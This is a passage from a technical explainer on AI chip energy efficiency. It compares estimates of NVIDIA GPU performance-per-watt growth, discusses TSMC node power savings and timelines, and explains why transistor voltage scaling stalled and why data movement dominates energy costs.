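The jump therefore multiplies the fitted annual growth by about 1.18. Without it, the MIT series would have grown by roughly 32% a year (1.554 / 1.18 ≈ 1.32). This is approximate because the real series has 18 chips, not 19, but removing the jump closes most of the gap between the MIT rate and the others.

The chips released since then support the lower rate. If performance per watt had grown 55.4% a year, it would have risen 22-fold between the V100 in 2017 and the B200 in 2024. It actually rose 5.4-fold, or 27% a year.

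Epoch AI separates Tensor Cores from ordinary cores. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* puts growth in 16-bit throughput at 36% a year and describes Tensor Cores as an additional improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two and find growth of 62% a year across all their GPUs. Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated that a chip's 16-bit Tensor Core rating is, on average, about eight times its ordinary 32-bit rating, and about 15 times for the H100. At the usual pace of one doubling every 2.3 years, an eightfold gain would take about seven years.

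Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for combining the two because both kinds of core share the space on a chip. NVIDIA can remove 64-bit cores to make room for more Tensor Cores, as it did in the B300, and a series that leaves out one kind would not show that trade-off. This is a good reason to combine them when measuring what AI developers gained between 2007 and 2025, but a weaker reason to expect 55% a year in future, because AI work could move from ordinary cores to Tensor Cores only once.

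### Other reasons the rates differ

The measured growth rate depends heavily on numerical precision, even within one dataset. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt in the supercomputers they studied grew 34% a year at 16 bits, but 51% when they rated each system at its fastest format, whether 32, 16 or 8 bits. At 8 bits alone, it grew 26% a year, although that series starts only in July 2021.

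Restricting the sample to the best chips changes little, at least within NVIDIA's range. The MIT group's 16-bit rate is similar for all 102 GPUs and for the 18 top performers. The top chips are faster but draw more power, and the two effects largely cancel out. Adding other manufacturers probably matters more. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Epoch's dataset, which had 170 devices when they compared the datasets, gives too much weight to chips that few people use.

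Analysts can avoid that problem by weighting each chip by its sales, as Epoch AI does for performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports growth of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, so a series ending in mid-2024 would have shown almost no growth. Performance per watt also rises in steps when new chips arrive, so its growth rate depends on where the series starts and ends.

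Counting power for the whole site instead of the chips alone has little effect on the supercomputer trend. Pilz and colleagues had power figures from the owners for only 15% of the systems in their dataset. For the rest, they multiplied the chips' total TDP by 2.03 to cover CPUs, networking and storage, and then by a site overhead that fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. In 2025, a 700 W H100 therefore counted as about 1,560 W. The constant 2.03 multiplier lowers all these efficiency estimates equally, so it doesn't affect their growth. The falling site overhead adds only about 1.7% a year. The supercomputer trend therefore mostly reflects chip efficiency, and it can't be used to tell whether the rest of the server became more or less efficient.

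The growth rate also varies with ownership. Among company-owned systems, 16-bit efficiency grew 27% a year, compared with 34% for all the leading systems. The lower rate is almost the same as the 28% a year from the V100 to the H100.

According to Sun and colleagues, the TDP of high-end GPUs rose from about 150 W to 300 W by 2010–2012 and then levelled off, because air and water cooling could not remove much more heat. NVIDIA therefore added the first Tensor Cores without raising power much, so nearly all of the extra speed was a gain in efficiency. Since the V100, TDP has grown by about 25% a year, so higher power now offsets much more of each gain in throughput.

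### Epoch's 2026 figures

Epoch AI still uses the 40% rate in *AI energy use* and in *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview it updated on 18 November 2026. But the overview also says that the efficiency of leading chips doubles every 2.7 years, which is inconsistent with that rate. Doubling every 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year, whereas growth of 40% a year would double efficiency every 2.1 years. Over ten years, the 40% rate would multiply performance per watt by 29, and the slower rate would multiply it by 13.

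In the overview's own example, the B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. That is a gain of about 32% a year, which is closer to the lower rate. The 2.7-year doubling time could be left over from 2023, when Epoch AI found the same figure for GPUs in general at 32-bit precision. Planners who use Epoch's figures should treat 29% and 40% a year as separate assumptions.

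### Why a single rate cannot show a slowdown

Most of these studies ended too early to show a slowdown after Hopper. Sun and colleagues published before the A100 came out, and both of Epoch's dated studies came before Blackwell. The data on supercomputers runs to March 2025, but Hopper chips provided more than three-quarters of those systems' performance.

The MIT data does include Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. To analyse it, Del Sozzo and colleagues used an exponential model:

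Y = αe^(βt), or equivalently ln Y = ln α + βt

Here Y is performance per watt, t is the year, and α and β are constants. On a logarithmic scale, the model is a straight line with slope β, and the annual growth rate is e^β − 1. If growth slows partway through, the fitted β is a little lower, but the model cannot represent the change itself. The confidence interval measures uncertainty in the average rate, so a narrow interval does not mean that the rate stayed constant.

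A close fit is not evidence of steady growth either. The MIT fit for 16-bit performance per watt has an R² of 0.96, where 1 would mean that every chip lay exactly on the line. But a single exponential fitted to an invented series that grows 60% a year for nine years and then 30% a year for another nine has an R² of 0.98. The fitted growth rate is 44% a year, even though the true rate halved. A change in the growth rate hardly affects R² because the total increase over such a long period is so large. In the MIT series, performance per watt rose about a thousandfold.

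### A model that allows the rate to change

Adding one term to the straight line lets it bend:

ln Y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

The new term is zero until year T and then increases by c every year. The slope is b before T and b + c afterwards, so a slowdown means c is negative. A statistical test then gives the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a bend at least this large if the growth rate had never changed. Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05.

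A model fitted to a series that begins in 2007 also needs a term that switches from 0 to 1 when Tensor Cores arrive. Without it, the one-time jump would show up as a change in the growth rate. Because the jump falls near the middle of the series, the result could be a false acceleration before 2017 or a false slowdown after it, depending on T.

The break year, T, should also be chosen for a reason outside the data, such as a change in manufacturing. An analyst who tries every year and keeps the one with the sharpest bend will often find a "break" in pure noise, and so needs a stricter significance threshold than 0.05.

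The 102 chips in the MIT dataset belong to only 12 architectures, and many are versions of the same silicon with different memory or power limits. The strength of the evidence on whether NVIDIA's progress slowed therefore depends more on the number of separate designs than on the number of products.

### Growth since 2017

Starting with the V100 excludes the Tensor Core jump. The table below shows both models fitted to NVIDIA's dense ratings, with the possible change placed at the H100 in 2022, roughly the middle of the period. The first row uses the V100, A100, H100, GB200, B300 and Rubin at 2,300 W. The second row is more favorable to recent chips because it replaces the GB200 with the B200, leaves out the B300 and assumes that Rubin keeps its full speed at 1,800 W. The third row is the lowest-precision comparison for the same six chips as the first.

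| Data | Single rate (90% interval) | Rate to 2022 | Rate after 2022 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, six chips | 19% (11–27%) | 30% | 7% | 0.10 |
| 16-bit, five chips, favourable choices | 22% (15–31%) | 29% | 14% | 0.28 |
| Lowest precision, six chips | 54% (43–66%) | 48% | 62% | 0.60 |

At 16 bits, the growth rate since 2017 is about 19% to 22% a year, less than half the MIT rate for 2007 to 2025. It is also below Epoch's 40%, as is the top of the wider interval, 31%. In both 16-bit rows, the growth rate falls by at least half after 2022. In the first row, the 90% intervals for the two periods barely overlap (18% to 43% and −5% to 20%).

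This is suggestive evidence of a slowdown at 16 bits, but it falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The p-value of 0.10 probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because the slowdown was already visible in the ratings before the test. The second row also shows that the result depends heavily on a few choices of chip and power limit.

At the lowest precision, there is no sign of a slowdown after 2022. The estimated rate of improvement rises because the later period includes the move to 4-bit arithmetic, but the increase could easily be due to chance. Testing for a change at Blackwell would better address whether these gains are now fading, but only the B300 and Rubin have come out since. The fixed 8-bit comparison also has too little data, with only four chips to fit the three constants in the model with a bend.

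With only six chips, the test has very little power. Given the scatter in the first row, growth would have had to fall from 30% a year to almost zero for the p-value to drop below 0.05. The test would most likely miss a fall from 30% to 15%, which would matter greatly to anyone planning a data centre.

The usual formulas also assume that each chip's distance from the trend is independent random noise, which isn't really true of NVIDIA's chips. The GB200 and B300 share most of their design, and Rubin's low 16-bit efficiency follows from NVIDIA's deliberate choices. The p-values are therefore only a rough guide to how surprising the pattern is.

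More chips will let the test detect smaller slowdowns. If NVIDIA releases Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028 as planned, and the scatter stays the same, eight chips would be enough to detect a slowdown from 30% a year to about 11%.

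## How much power does each new TSMC node save?

A new TSMC node typically cuts a circuit's power by about 30% at the same clock speed. That saving has changed little since N7 entered production in 2018, but the wait for each new node has grown from two years to nearly three. The yearly gain in performance per watt from manufacturing has therefore fallen from about 20% to about 14%. These figures rest on TSMC's own estimates for moving an equivalent circuit to a newer node. They exclude the changes in number formats and chip design that affect NVIDIA's ratings.

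### TSMC's figures for each step

The same-speed power saving is how much less power a circuit uses on a new node at its old clock speed. The same-power speed gain is how much its clock speed can rise without using more power than before. A designer can take either benefit in full or some of each.

| Step | Same-speed power saving | Same-power speed gain | Chip density | Volume production of the newer node |
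|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 30% | 15% | – | 2020 |
| N5 to N3E | 34% | 18% | about 1.3× | 2023 |
| N3E to N2 | 30% | 15% | over 1.15× | Late 2025 |
| N2 to A14 | 25–30% | 10–15% | about 1.2× | 2028 (planned) |
| N2P to A16 | 15–20% | 8–10% | up to 1.1× | Late 2026 or 2027 (planned) |

N3E is the mainstream version of TSMC's 3 nm technology, and N2P is an improved N2 that runs about 5% faster. Chip density is the number of transistors per unit area in a typical mix of 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory (SRAM) and 20% analogue circuits.

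The N2 figures come from TSMC's research page *Transistor Structure*, which includes the abstract of a 2024 conference paper. The abstract compares N2 with the "previous 3nm node" but doesn't name N3E. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave the A14 figures in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, and they match those in Keller's *Proliferating AI Advancements* (2025). TSMC publishes the A16 comparison on its technology page.

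The table's N5 and N3E figures come from TSMC announcements that Shilov (2022) collected in *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*. That article dates N5 to 2022. This is probably a misprint for 2020, because TSMC says that N4, a later version of N5, started in 2022.

### Why 30% less power beats 15% more speed

A 30% power saving means the circuit does the same work with 70% of the energy, so it does 1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43 times as much work per joule. A 15% speed gain at the same power gives only 1.15 times as much. Both figures are for the same transistors, and most of the difference between them comes from voltage.

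The power a circuit spends on switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistors and wires hold at a given voltage), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. The energy per clock cycle is P ÷ f, or C × V². A transistor needs a higher voltage to switch faster, so a faster clock makes every cycle more expensive.

If the designer takes the speed gain, the chip runs 15% more cycles on the same power, so the energy per cycle falls to 1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87 of the old value. If the designer takes the power saving instead, it falls to 0.70. Assuming C is the same in both cases, the voltage in the second case must be √(0.70 ÷ 0.87) ≈ 0.90 of the voltage in the first. Giving up the extra speed lets the designer lower the voltage by about 10%, which cuts the energy per cycle by a further 20%. This estimate ignores leakage, the current that flows even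 when a transistor is off.

AI chips fall between the same-speed and same-power cases, and NVIDIA's position has moved. Clock speed rose 24% from the V100 (1.53 GHz) to Blackwell (about 1.90 GHz). Over roughly the same nodes, TSMC claims speed gains of 30% from N16 to N7, 15% from N7 to N5 and 11% from N5 to N4P, which multiply to 66%. NVIDIA used well under half of that to raise clock speed, so the same-speed figure is probably the better guide for those generations. Rubin's clock is about 25% faster than Blackwell's, which is more than the 18% TSMC claims for the whole step from N5 to N3E, so the same-power figure is nearer for Rubin at full power. Capping the chip's power moves it back towards the larger same-speed gain.

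### From N7 to A14

TSMC claims that A14 (2028) has 4.2 times the power efficiency of N7 (2018) and 1.83 times the speed at the same power, according to a company slide described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14*. Compared with N2, TSMC claims A14 uses 27% less power or runs 16% faster.

Multiplying the individual steps gives nearly the same totals:

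Power: 0.70 × 0.66 × 0.70 × 0.73 = 0.236, and 1 ÷ 0.236 ≈ 4.2

Speed: 1.15 × 1.18 × 1.15 × 1.16 ≈ 1.81

A 4.2-fold gain over ten years is about 15% a year. The uncertainty in TSMC's ranges hardly matters here. If N2 and A14 each save anywhere from 25% to 30%, the total is between 3.8 and 4.4 times, or 14% to 16% a year. (NVIDIA's 16-bit performance per watt also rose 4.2-fold between the V100 and Rubin, but that is a coincidence, because the years and nodes are different.)

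The 4.2 figure compares a circuit built on A14 with one built on N7 in 2018, with both running at the N7 circuit's clock speed. A company that used every improvement to raise speed rather than cut power would get 1.83 times the work per joule over the decade, or about 6% a year. Since real chips have done some of both, 15% a year is close to an upper limit on what these four steps could contribute to a logic circuit.

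### The time between nodes

The next table converts each saving to an annualised gain, using calendar years.

| Step | Power saving | Work per joule | Years | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 30% | 1.43× | 2 | 20% |
| N5 to N3E | 34% | 1.52× | 3 | 15% |
| N3E to N2 | 30% | 1.43× | 2 | 20% |
| N2 to A14 | 27% | 1.37× | 3 | 11% |
| N7 to A14 | 76% | 4.2× | 10 | 15% |

The yearly gains vary partly because whole years are a coarse measure and partly because N3E was TSMC's second version of 3 nm. TSMC's slide omits the first, N3B, which was used mainly by Apple and Intel. An average over several nodes is more reliable. N5 entered production in the first half of 2020 and A14 is due in the second half of 2028, so the three steps between them will take a little over eight years, or about two and three-quarter years each.

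With a 30% saving per node, the effect of the longer wait is:

Every 2 years: 1.43^(1/2) ≈ 1.20, or 20% a year

Every 2¾ years: 1.43^(1/2.75) ≈ 1.14, or 14% a year

Over ten years, a node every two years would bring five steps and a gain of about 5.9 times. Four steps bring 4.2.

Older data fits the same pattern. TSMC says N7 uses 55% less power than its 16 nm node, N16, and that it first produced 16 nm chips in 2014. That is a 2.2-fold efficiency gain in about four years, or 22% a year. TSMC also had a 10 nm node between the two, so the saving averaged about 33% per step, only slightly more than today.

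TSMC's power savings per node have been fairly steady since 2014, at about 33%, 33%, 30%, 34%, 30% and 27%, though the last figure is still a forecast. Data-centre planners work in years, however, and the yearly rate of progress has slowed by roughly a third.

TSMC's smaller updates don't make up the difference. It now plans a new node for phones and PCs every year and one for AI chips every two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). One of the yearly updates, N2U, will use 8% to 10% less power than N2P. But these updates deliver part of A14's power savings early, without increasing the total savings by 2028. A14 saves 27% compared with N2 but only 23% compared with N2P, as Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*.

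A quick return to the old pace is also unlikely because Wei says it now takes five to seven years to develop a node, build the factories and reach high volume. He attributes this to the growing complexity of the technology. Wei also plans to wait until 2030 to introduce High-NA EUV, a more precise and very expensive machine for printing circuits, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of the October 2026 earnings call.

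### Smaller density gains and dearer wafers

Density has slowed more than power. N7 had three times the logic density of N16, a gain of about 1.7 times for each of the two node steps. Density rose about 1.3 times from N5 to N3E and a little over 1.15 times from N3E to N2, and it should rise about 1.2 times from N2 to A14. These newer figures slightly understate the gains in logic because they include memory and analogue circuits, which barely shrink any more, while the N7 figure covers logic alone. TSMC expects A14 to have 1.23 times the logic density of N2, still far below the earlier 1.7.

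On-chip memory is becoming denser and more energy-efficient. TSMC's N2 paper gives a density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre, and IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a report on TSMC's November forum in Munich, gives 48 for A14. TSMC also told the forum that A14's memory would be 24% more energy-efficient than N2P's and have 38% more bandwidth per unit of area, according to ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *TSMC plant A14-Serienstart für 2028 und CoWoS mit bis zu 24 HBM-Stacks* (2026).

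Small density gains also affect how much of the power saving reaches a customer. Suppose NVIDIA replaces an N3E die with an N2 die of the same area and keeps the clock speed. The new die fits 15% more circuits, each using 70% as much power, so total power falls to 81% of the old level while throughput rises by only 15%. NVIDIA could use the spare power to run more silicon at the old clock speed, which preserves the 1.43-fold gain in work per joule, or to raise the clock, which needs no extra silicon but loses part of that gain.

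Silicon is scarce, which favours running chips at higher clock speeds. 虎嗅网's *台积电2026年Q2营收402亿美元超预期，毛利率67.7%但AI叙事难满意* (2026) reports that TSMC's 3 nm lines were running at full capacity in mid-2026. By the article's calculation, TSMC earned an average of $9,271 per wafer across all its nodes in the second quarter, up 7.8% from the first. Part of that increase came from customers moving to newer, more expensive nodes rather than from price rises.

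TSMC doesn't publish prices by node, but IT之家 reports that wafer prices could rise by up to 20% in 2027. If a wafer costs 20% more and holds 15% more transistors, each transistor costs about 4% more, whereas new nodes were once expected to make transistors cheaper. New nodes are also expensive for TSMC at first. The company expected early N2 production to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026.

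Higher wafer prices matter less for AI chips than for phones. A standard 300 mm wafer fits about 60 large GPU dies. Even if a wafer cost three times TSMC's average revenue per wafer, each die would cost about $460 before allowing for defects. A 20% price rise would then add roughly $190 to a data-centre GPU with two dies, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Progress per dollar has therefore slowed most for companies whose silicon makes up a large share of their products' price, while an AI company short of electricity would probably pay the higher price for a 30% power saving.

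### Power from the back of the wafer

Unlike the other nodes in the table, A16 saves power by moving the power wires to the back of the wafer. It is otherwise essentially N2P, and its transistors are hardly any smaller.

In a conventional chip, power wires and signal wires share the metal layers above the transistors. Current passes down through many layers of thin metal, whose resistance lowers the voltage that reaches the transistors. Engineers call this loss IR drop because it equals current (I) times resistance (R). To compensate, the chip needs a higher supply voltage. Raising the voltage by 5% increases switching power by about 10%, because switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage.

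TSMC calls its solution Super Power Rail. As 李 explains in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*, vertical contacts on the back of the wafer connect the power supply directly to each transistor's source and drain, the two terminals that current flows between. This gives power a shorter path with less resistance and leaves more room for signal wires on the front of the wafer. Large chips that draw a lot of power benefit most. IT之家 reports that only AI companies currently want A16, and that NVIDIA will be the first customer, for its Feynman GPUs.

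A16's 15% to 20% power saving means 1.18 to 1.25 times the work per joule, more than half of what a full node brings. The gain comes from moving the power wires to the back of the chip, which TSMC can do only once. A14 doesn't have this feature, but TSMC plans to combine the two in A12, due in 2029. It expects A12 to be 2.3 times as efficient as N3P, the node NVIDIA uses for Rubin. This is plausible, since going from N3E to A14 brings about 1.96 times the work per joule, and multiplying that by 1.18, the low end of A16's improvement, gives 2.3.

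NVIDIA's efficiency gains from new nodes may speed up for a while even though TSMC's have slowed. NVIDIA plans to go straight from N3P with Rubin in 2026 to A16 with Feynman in 2028. According to TSMC, N2P uses 36% less power than N3E at the same speed, and A16 uses 15% to 20% less than N2P. Together, these reductions mean A16 does 1.84 to 1.95 times as much work per joule as N3E. The gain over N3P will be somewhat smaller, because N3P already improves on N3E, but NVIDIA would still get most of a two-node improvement in two years. That pace can't last, because NVIDIA will then have caught up with TSMC's newest node for AI chips.

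### When A16 and A14 will arrive

TSMC's schedule for delivering power from the back of the wafer has slipped more than once. In 2022, TSMC presented the feature as part of its N2 platform, due in late 2025. It later dropped the feature from N2P and moved it to A16, which it announced for late 2026 (AnandTech, *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026*). In April 2026, the company's roadmap listed A16 under 2027. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC senior vice president, said the process would be ready in 2026 but that the "actual product ramp depends on customers".

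More recent reports put the start of A16 production slightly earlier. 李 reported in August that TSMC had finished developing A16 and planned volume production for the fourth quarter of 2026. At the end of November, IT之家 reported that production would start around the turn of the year, with the first chips about a year later. So A16 could enter volume production on time and still not affect data centres until 2028, when Feynman is due.

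TSMC's A14 is on schedule for risk production (early manufacturing before the process has fully qualified) in 2027 and volume production in 2028. In July 2026, its test chips reached almost 90% of their target performance, and nearly 90% of its SRAM test chips worked. That was more than two years before planned volume production, while N2 had reached similar performance, with a slightly lower SRAM yield, by April 2024, about a year and a half before its own. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* suggests that A14 production could start early if customers' designs are ready. In November, TSMC released version 0.9 of the design kit, the rules and models that engineers need to design an A14 chip.

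### How far to trust the claims

The saving depends on the circuit TSMC uses for the comparison. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) puts N2's power saving at 24% to 35%, or 1.32 to 1.54 times the work per joule. It also reports that N2's transistors have their clearest advantage at low supply voltages of 0.5 to 0.6 V. A GPU running at full speed generally needs a higher voltage, so it may gain less than a phone chip.

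TSMC's wording also varies. Its website lists "up to" 30% less power for A14, while Wei gives 25% to 30%. A 25% saving would mean 1.33 times the work per joule instead of 1.43. The choice of baseline makes a similar difference. The 23% saving over N2P is equivalent to about 30% over N2, more than the 27% saving over N2, because N2P itself uses about 9% less power than N2 on TSMC's figures.

Sources differ on what A16's 8% to 10% speed gain means. In a TSMC statement quoted by Wccftech, the gain is at the same supply voltage, but 李 gives it at the same power. A faster clock at the same voltage uses more power, so if TSMC's wording is right, the gain at the same power would be smaller. The power saving is therefore the safer number to use for A16.

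A chip's layout also affects how much power it uses. On the slide that compares N7 with A14, TSMC credits AI-based layout software and better wiring choices with a further 7% power saving. That is close to the 8% to 10% it claims for N2U, a minor node, so two companies' chips on the same node can differ in power use by almost as much as a minor node saves.

These figures cover only the circuits TSMC makes, while a GPU's rated power also includes its HBM stacks, which come from other manufacturers. If TSMC's silicon used 70% of a module's power and the rest stayed the same, a 30% saving on the silicon would cut the module's power by 21%. The module would then do 1.27 times as much work per joule, compared with 1.43 times if the 30% saving applied to the whole module.

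## Why do smaller transistors save less energy than they once did?

Smaller transistors save less energy than they once did because the voltage they run on has almost stopped falling. When voltage and dimensions shrank together, each new generation cut the energy used per switch by about two-thirds. Shrinking a transistor at a fixed voltage saves only about 30%, which is also TSMC's typical figure for a new node. Wires, on-chip memory and links between chips have improved even more slowly, so fetching a number from memory can now take hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it.

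### Switching and leakage

Almost all digital chips use complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) circuits. These pair transistors so that one connects the output to the supply voltage and the other connects it to ground. To change the output from 0 to 1, the circuit charges a wire and the transistors attached to it. To change it back, the circuit drains that charge to ground, and the energy becomes heat. The chip's power is

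P = α × C × V² × f + V × I

The first term is the earlier formula for switching power multiplied by an activity factor, α. This factor is the share of the chip's total capacitance, C, that the chip charges in an average cycle, typically about 10%. The second term is the power lost to the leakage current, I.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. The table compares two ways of shrinking a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 times their old size: lowering the voltage by the same factor and keeping it fixed.

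| Relative to the old transistor | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Energy per switch (C × V²) | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Switches per joule | 2.9 | 1.43 |
| Transistors per unit area | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Heat per unit area, old clock speed | 0.7 | 1.43 |
| Heat per unit area, clock 1.43 times as fast | 1.0 | 2.04 |

Under Dennard scaling, a chipmaker could double the number of transistors and run them 43% faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. At a fixed voltage, the same changes double the heat.

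Voltage has fallen far less than Dennard scaling requires. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the standard reference figures for 45 nm chips assume 0.9 V. Five scaling steps, roughly the distance from 45 nm to 7 nm, would have lowered that to 0.15 V, but today's processors need about 0.7 V. Clock speeds levelled off around 2005. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, link this to a later slowdown in supercomputers, whose average performance grew about 460-fold per decade until 2013 and 28-fold per decade afterwards.

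Sun and colleagues found that heat per unit area stayed roughly steady across most nodes from 2000 to 2019, though it was unusually high for the eight 7 nm GPUs in their data. But designers can hold heat steady by limiting clock speeds and switching off idle circuits, so the steady trend is weak evidence that Dennard scaling lasted that long.

The match between TSMC's 30% and the fixed-voltage column is partly a coincidence, because recent nodes come nowhere near shrinking lengths to 0.7 times their previous size. N2 is about 1.15 times as dense as N3E, so lengths shrink only to about 0.93 times their previous size. That alone would cut capacitance by about 7%. Most of N2's power saving must therefore come from better transistors and layouts, including transistors that reach the old speed at a slightly lower voltage.

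### Why voltage stopped falling

The gate of a transistor controls an energy barrier between the source and the drain. Above a certain gate voltage, the threshold, current flows freely. Below it, the current shrinks but never reaches zero, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier anyway. Cutting the current tenfold takes a gate voltage lower by at least

(kT ÷ q) × ln 10 ≈ 60 mV

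at room temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. In a chip running at 80 °C, the minimum is about 70 mV.

Suppose a transistor has a threshold of 300 mV. At room temperature, its leakage when off is at best 10^5 times smaller than its current at the threshold. One step of Dennard scaling would lower the threshold to 210 mV and raise the leakage by a factor of 10^(90/60), or about 32. Keeping the threshold at 300 mV and lowering only the supply voltage avoids the extra leakage but slows the chip, because the current that charges the next circuit depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold.

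Differences between transistors make low voltages harder to use. A transistor whose threshold voltage is 60 mV below its neighbour's leaks about ten times as much, while one whose threshold is 60 mV above switches later. The supply voltage must be high enough for the slowest transistors that matter, and a 60 mV difference is 12% of a 0.5 V supply but 6% of a 1 V supply.

Theory allows far lower voltages than this. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, review estimates of the minimum voltage that range from 36 mV to 0.5 V. At 36 mV, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, so errors would be common. Some circuits use the least energy per operation at around 0.2 V. Below that, they run so slowly that the added leakage outweighs the saving from the lower voltage. The 0.5 V estimate includes another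 0.3 V to give the transistors a useful speed.

In the talk *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Dally (2023), also put the lowest practical voltage at about 0.5 V. He presented a small 5 nm research chip that ran at up to 1,760 MHz at 1.05 V but only 152 MHz at 0.46 V. The lower voltage cuts switching energy about fivefold, but matching the throughput at 1.05 V would take nearly 12 times as much silicon.

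Large GPUs also have a voltage floor. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo et al., 2026) measured the voltage of NVIDIA's B200 and found that it rises steeply near the top clock speed but is flat at low speeds. Slowing the chip in the flat region still reduces power but no longer reduces the switching energy of each operation.

### What FinFET and gate-all-around transistors recovered

In older, flat transistors, the gate touches only one side of the channel that carries the current. As channels became shorter, the drain's voltage, as well as the gate's, began to lower the energy barrier that blocks current, and each tenfold cut in current took well over 60 mV of gate voltage. Leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power in 1-micrometre chips to about 10% at 100 nm, according to estimates that Ho and colleagues cite. Industry forecasts from the early 2000s were that leakage would exceed switching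 power within the decade.

New transistor shapes helped prevent that. A FinFET has a raised channel with the gate on three sides, and a gate-all-around transistor has thin sheets of silicon with the gate on all four. TSMC used FinFETs from its 16 nm node to N3 and switched to gate-all-around at N2. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion older transistors, as many as the H100 has, would leak about 520 W, while the same number of FinFETs would leak about 0.01 W. GPU designers accept leakier transistors in return for speed, so the FinFET figure is probably far too low for a GPU, but the improvement was large.

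Both designs bring the transistor closer to the 60 mV limit without breaking it, so they allow a small reduction in voltage rather than a return to Dennard scaling. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy et al., 2026) concludes that voltage scaling has effectively ended, though capacitance still falls with each node. The paper simulates a modern gate-all-around transistor with a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads. At 0.7 V, C × V² is about 31 attojoules (aJ, or millionths of a picojoule), and parasitic capacitance raises this to as much as 50 aJ.

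### Wires, SRAM and off-chip links

A wire's capacitance depends on its length and spacing, so making the wire thinner hardly reduces it. Ho and colleagues found that roadmaps from 2007 to 2022 all gave a wire capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. At 0.7 V, moving one bit one millimetre therefore takes about 0.1 picojoules (pJ), which matches Dally's figure. Dally estimates that adding numbers takes about 0.001 pJ per bit, so an addition uses as much energy as moving its data 10 micrometres.

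Shrinking an adder shortens the wires inside it. But NVIDIA fills the freed space with more circuits instead of making its dies smaller, so a bit that crosses the whole die travels as far as before. In Dally's example, a 48 mm round trip across a GPU uses 4.8 pJ per bit.

On-chip memory (SRAM) also shrinks poorly. Its cells already use some of the smallest transistors on the chip, and small differences between those transistors can make a cell lose its bit. *Exstill* (2026) summarises a comparison that Jouppi and others at Google published in 2021, covering 45 nm to 7 nm:

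| | Improvement in energy, 45 nm to 7 nm |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.1–4.3 times |
| Reading a small SRAM | 1.3–2.4 times |
| Driving a wire, per unit of length | Under 2 times |

Five steps of Dennard scaling would have made everything about 210 times as energy-efficient. Five full shrinks at a fixed voltage would have given a factor of 5.9, but the efficiency of arithmetic improved by less than that. SRAM density at 7 nm was only about a fifth of what ideal scaling from 65 nm would have produced, and Google's engineers expected 5 nm to increase that density by just 13%.

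*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16-bit throughput per chip in Google's AI chips rose about 50-fold from 2017 to 2025, while the main on-chip memory grew only fourfold, from 32 to 128 MiB. The paper attributes the memory's smaller increase to slow growth in SRAM density. Each unit of throughput now has less than a tenth as much of this memory as in 2017, and data that doesn't fit must come from HBM. TSMC's density figures for N2 and A14 suggest a modest recovery, of about 26% in one node.

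Off-chip links must drive signals through packages, boards and cables, whose size does not depend on the transistors. Published estimates of their energy use run from about 1 to 10 pJ per bit. HBM avoids the longest of these paths by sitting beside the processor, but it still has long internal wires. *RPU* (2026) models HBM3e, a recent version, at about 3.4 pJ per bit. About 0.4 pJ of that goes to opening a row of memory cells and crossing the interface to the processor, and nearly all the rest goes to moving the bit across a memory die and down through the stack.

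### What it costs to move a number

The next table shows the energy needed to use or move one 16-bit number. The register row uses Dally's 2023 figure of 0.05 pJ per bit for small memories. The other rows are A100 figures that *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collected from earlier benchmarks and NVIDIA's published estimates.

| Action | Energy | Relative to one operation |
|---|---|---|
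| One matrix operation | 0.70 pJ | 1 |
| Read from registers | About 0.8 pJ | About 1 |
| Read from shared memory, beside the cores | 25 pJ | 36 |
| Read from L2 cache, shared by the whole chip | 75 pJ | 108 |
| Send to another GPU | 128 pJ | 183 |
| Read from HBM | 210 pJ | 300 |

These energy figures appear to be reliable. Karfakis and colleagues added them up for 127 runs of language models on a single A100, included the chip's idle power, and came within about 4% of the measured energy on average. They also estimated that about two-thirds of the energy of an HBM read is used on the GPU itself, where the data has to cross the chip, so better memory stacks alone could save at most the remaining third.

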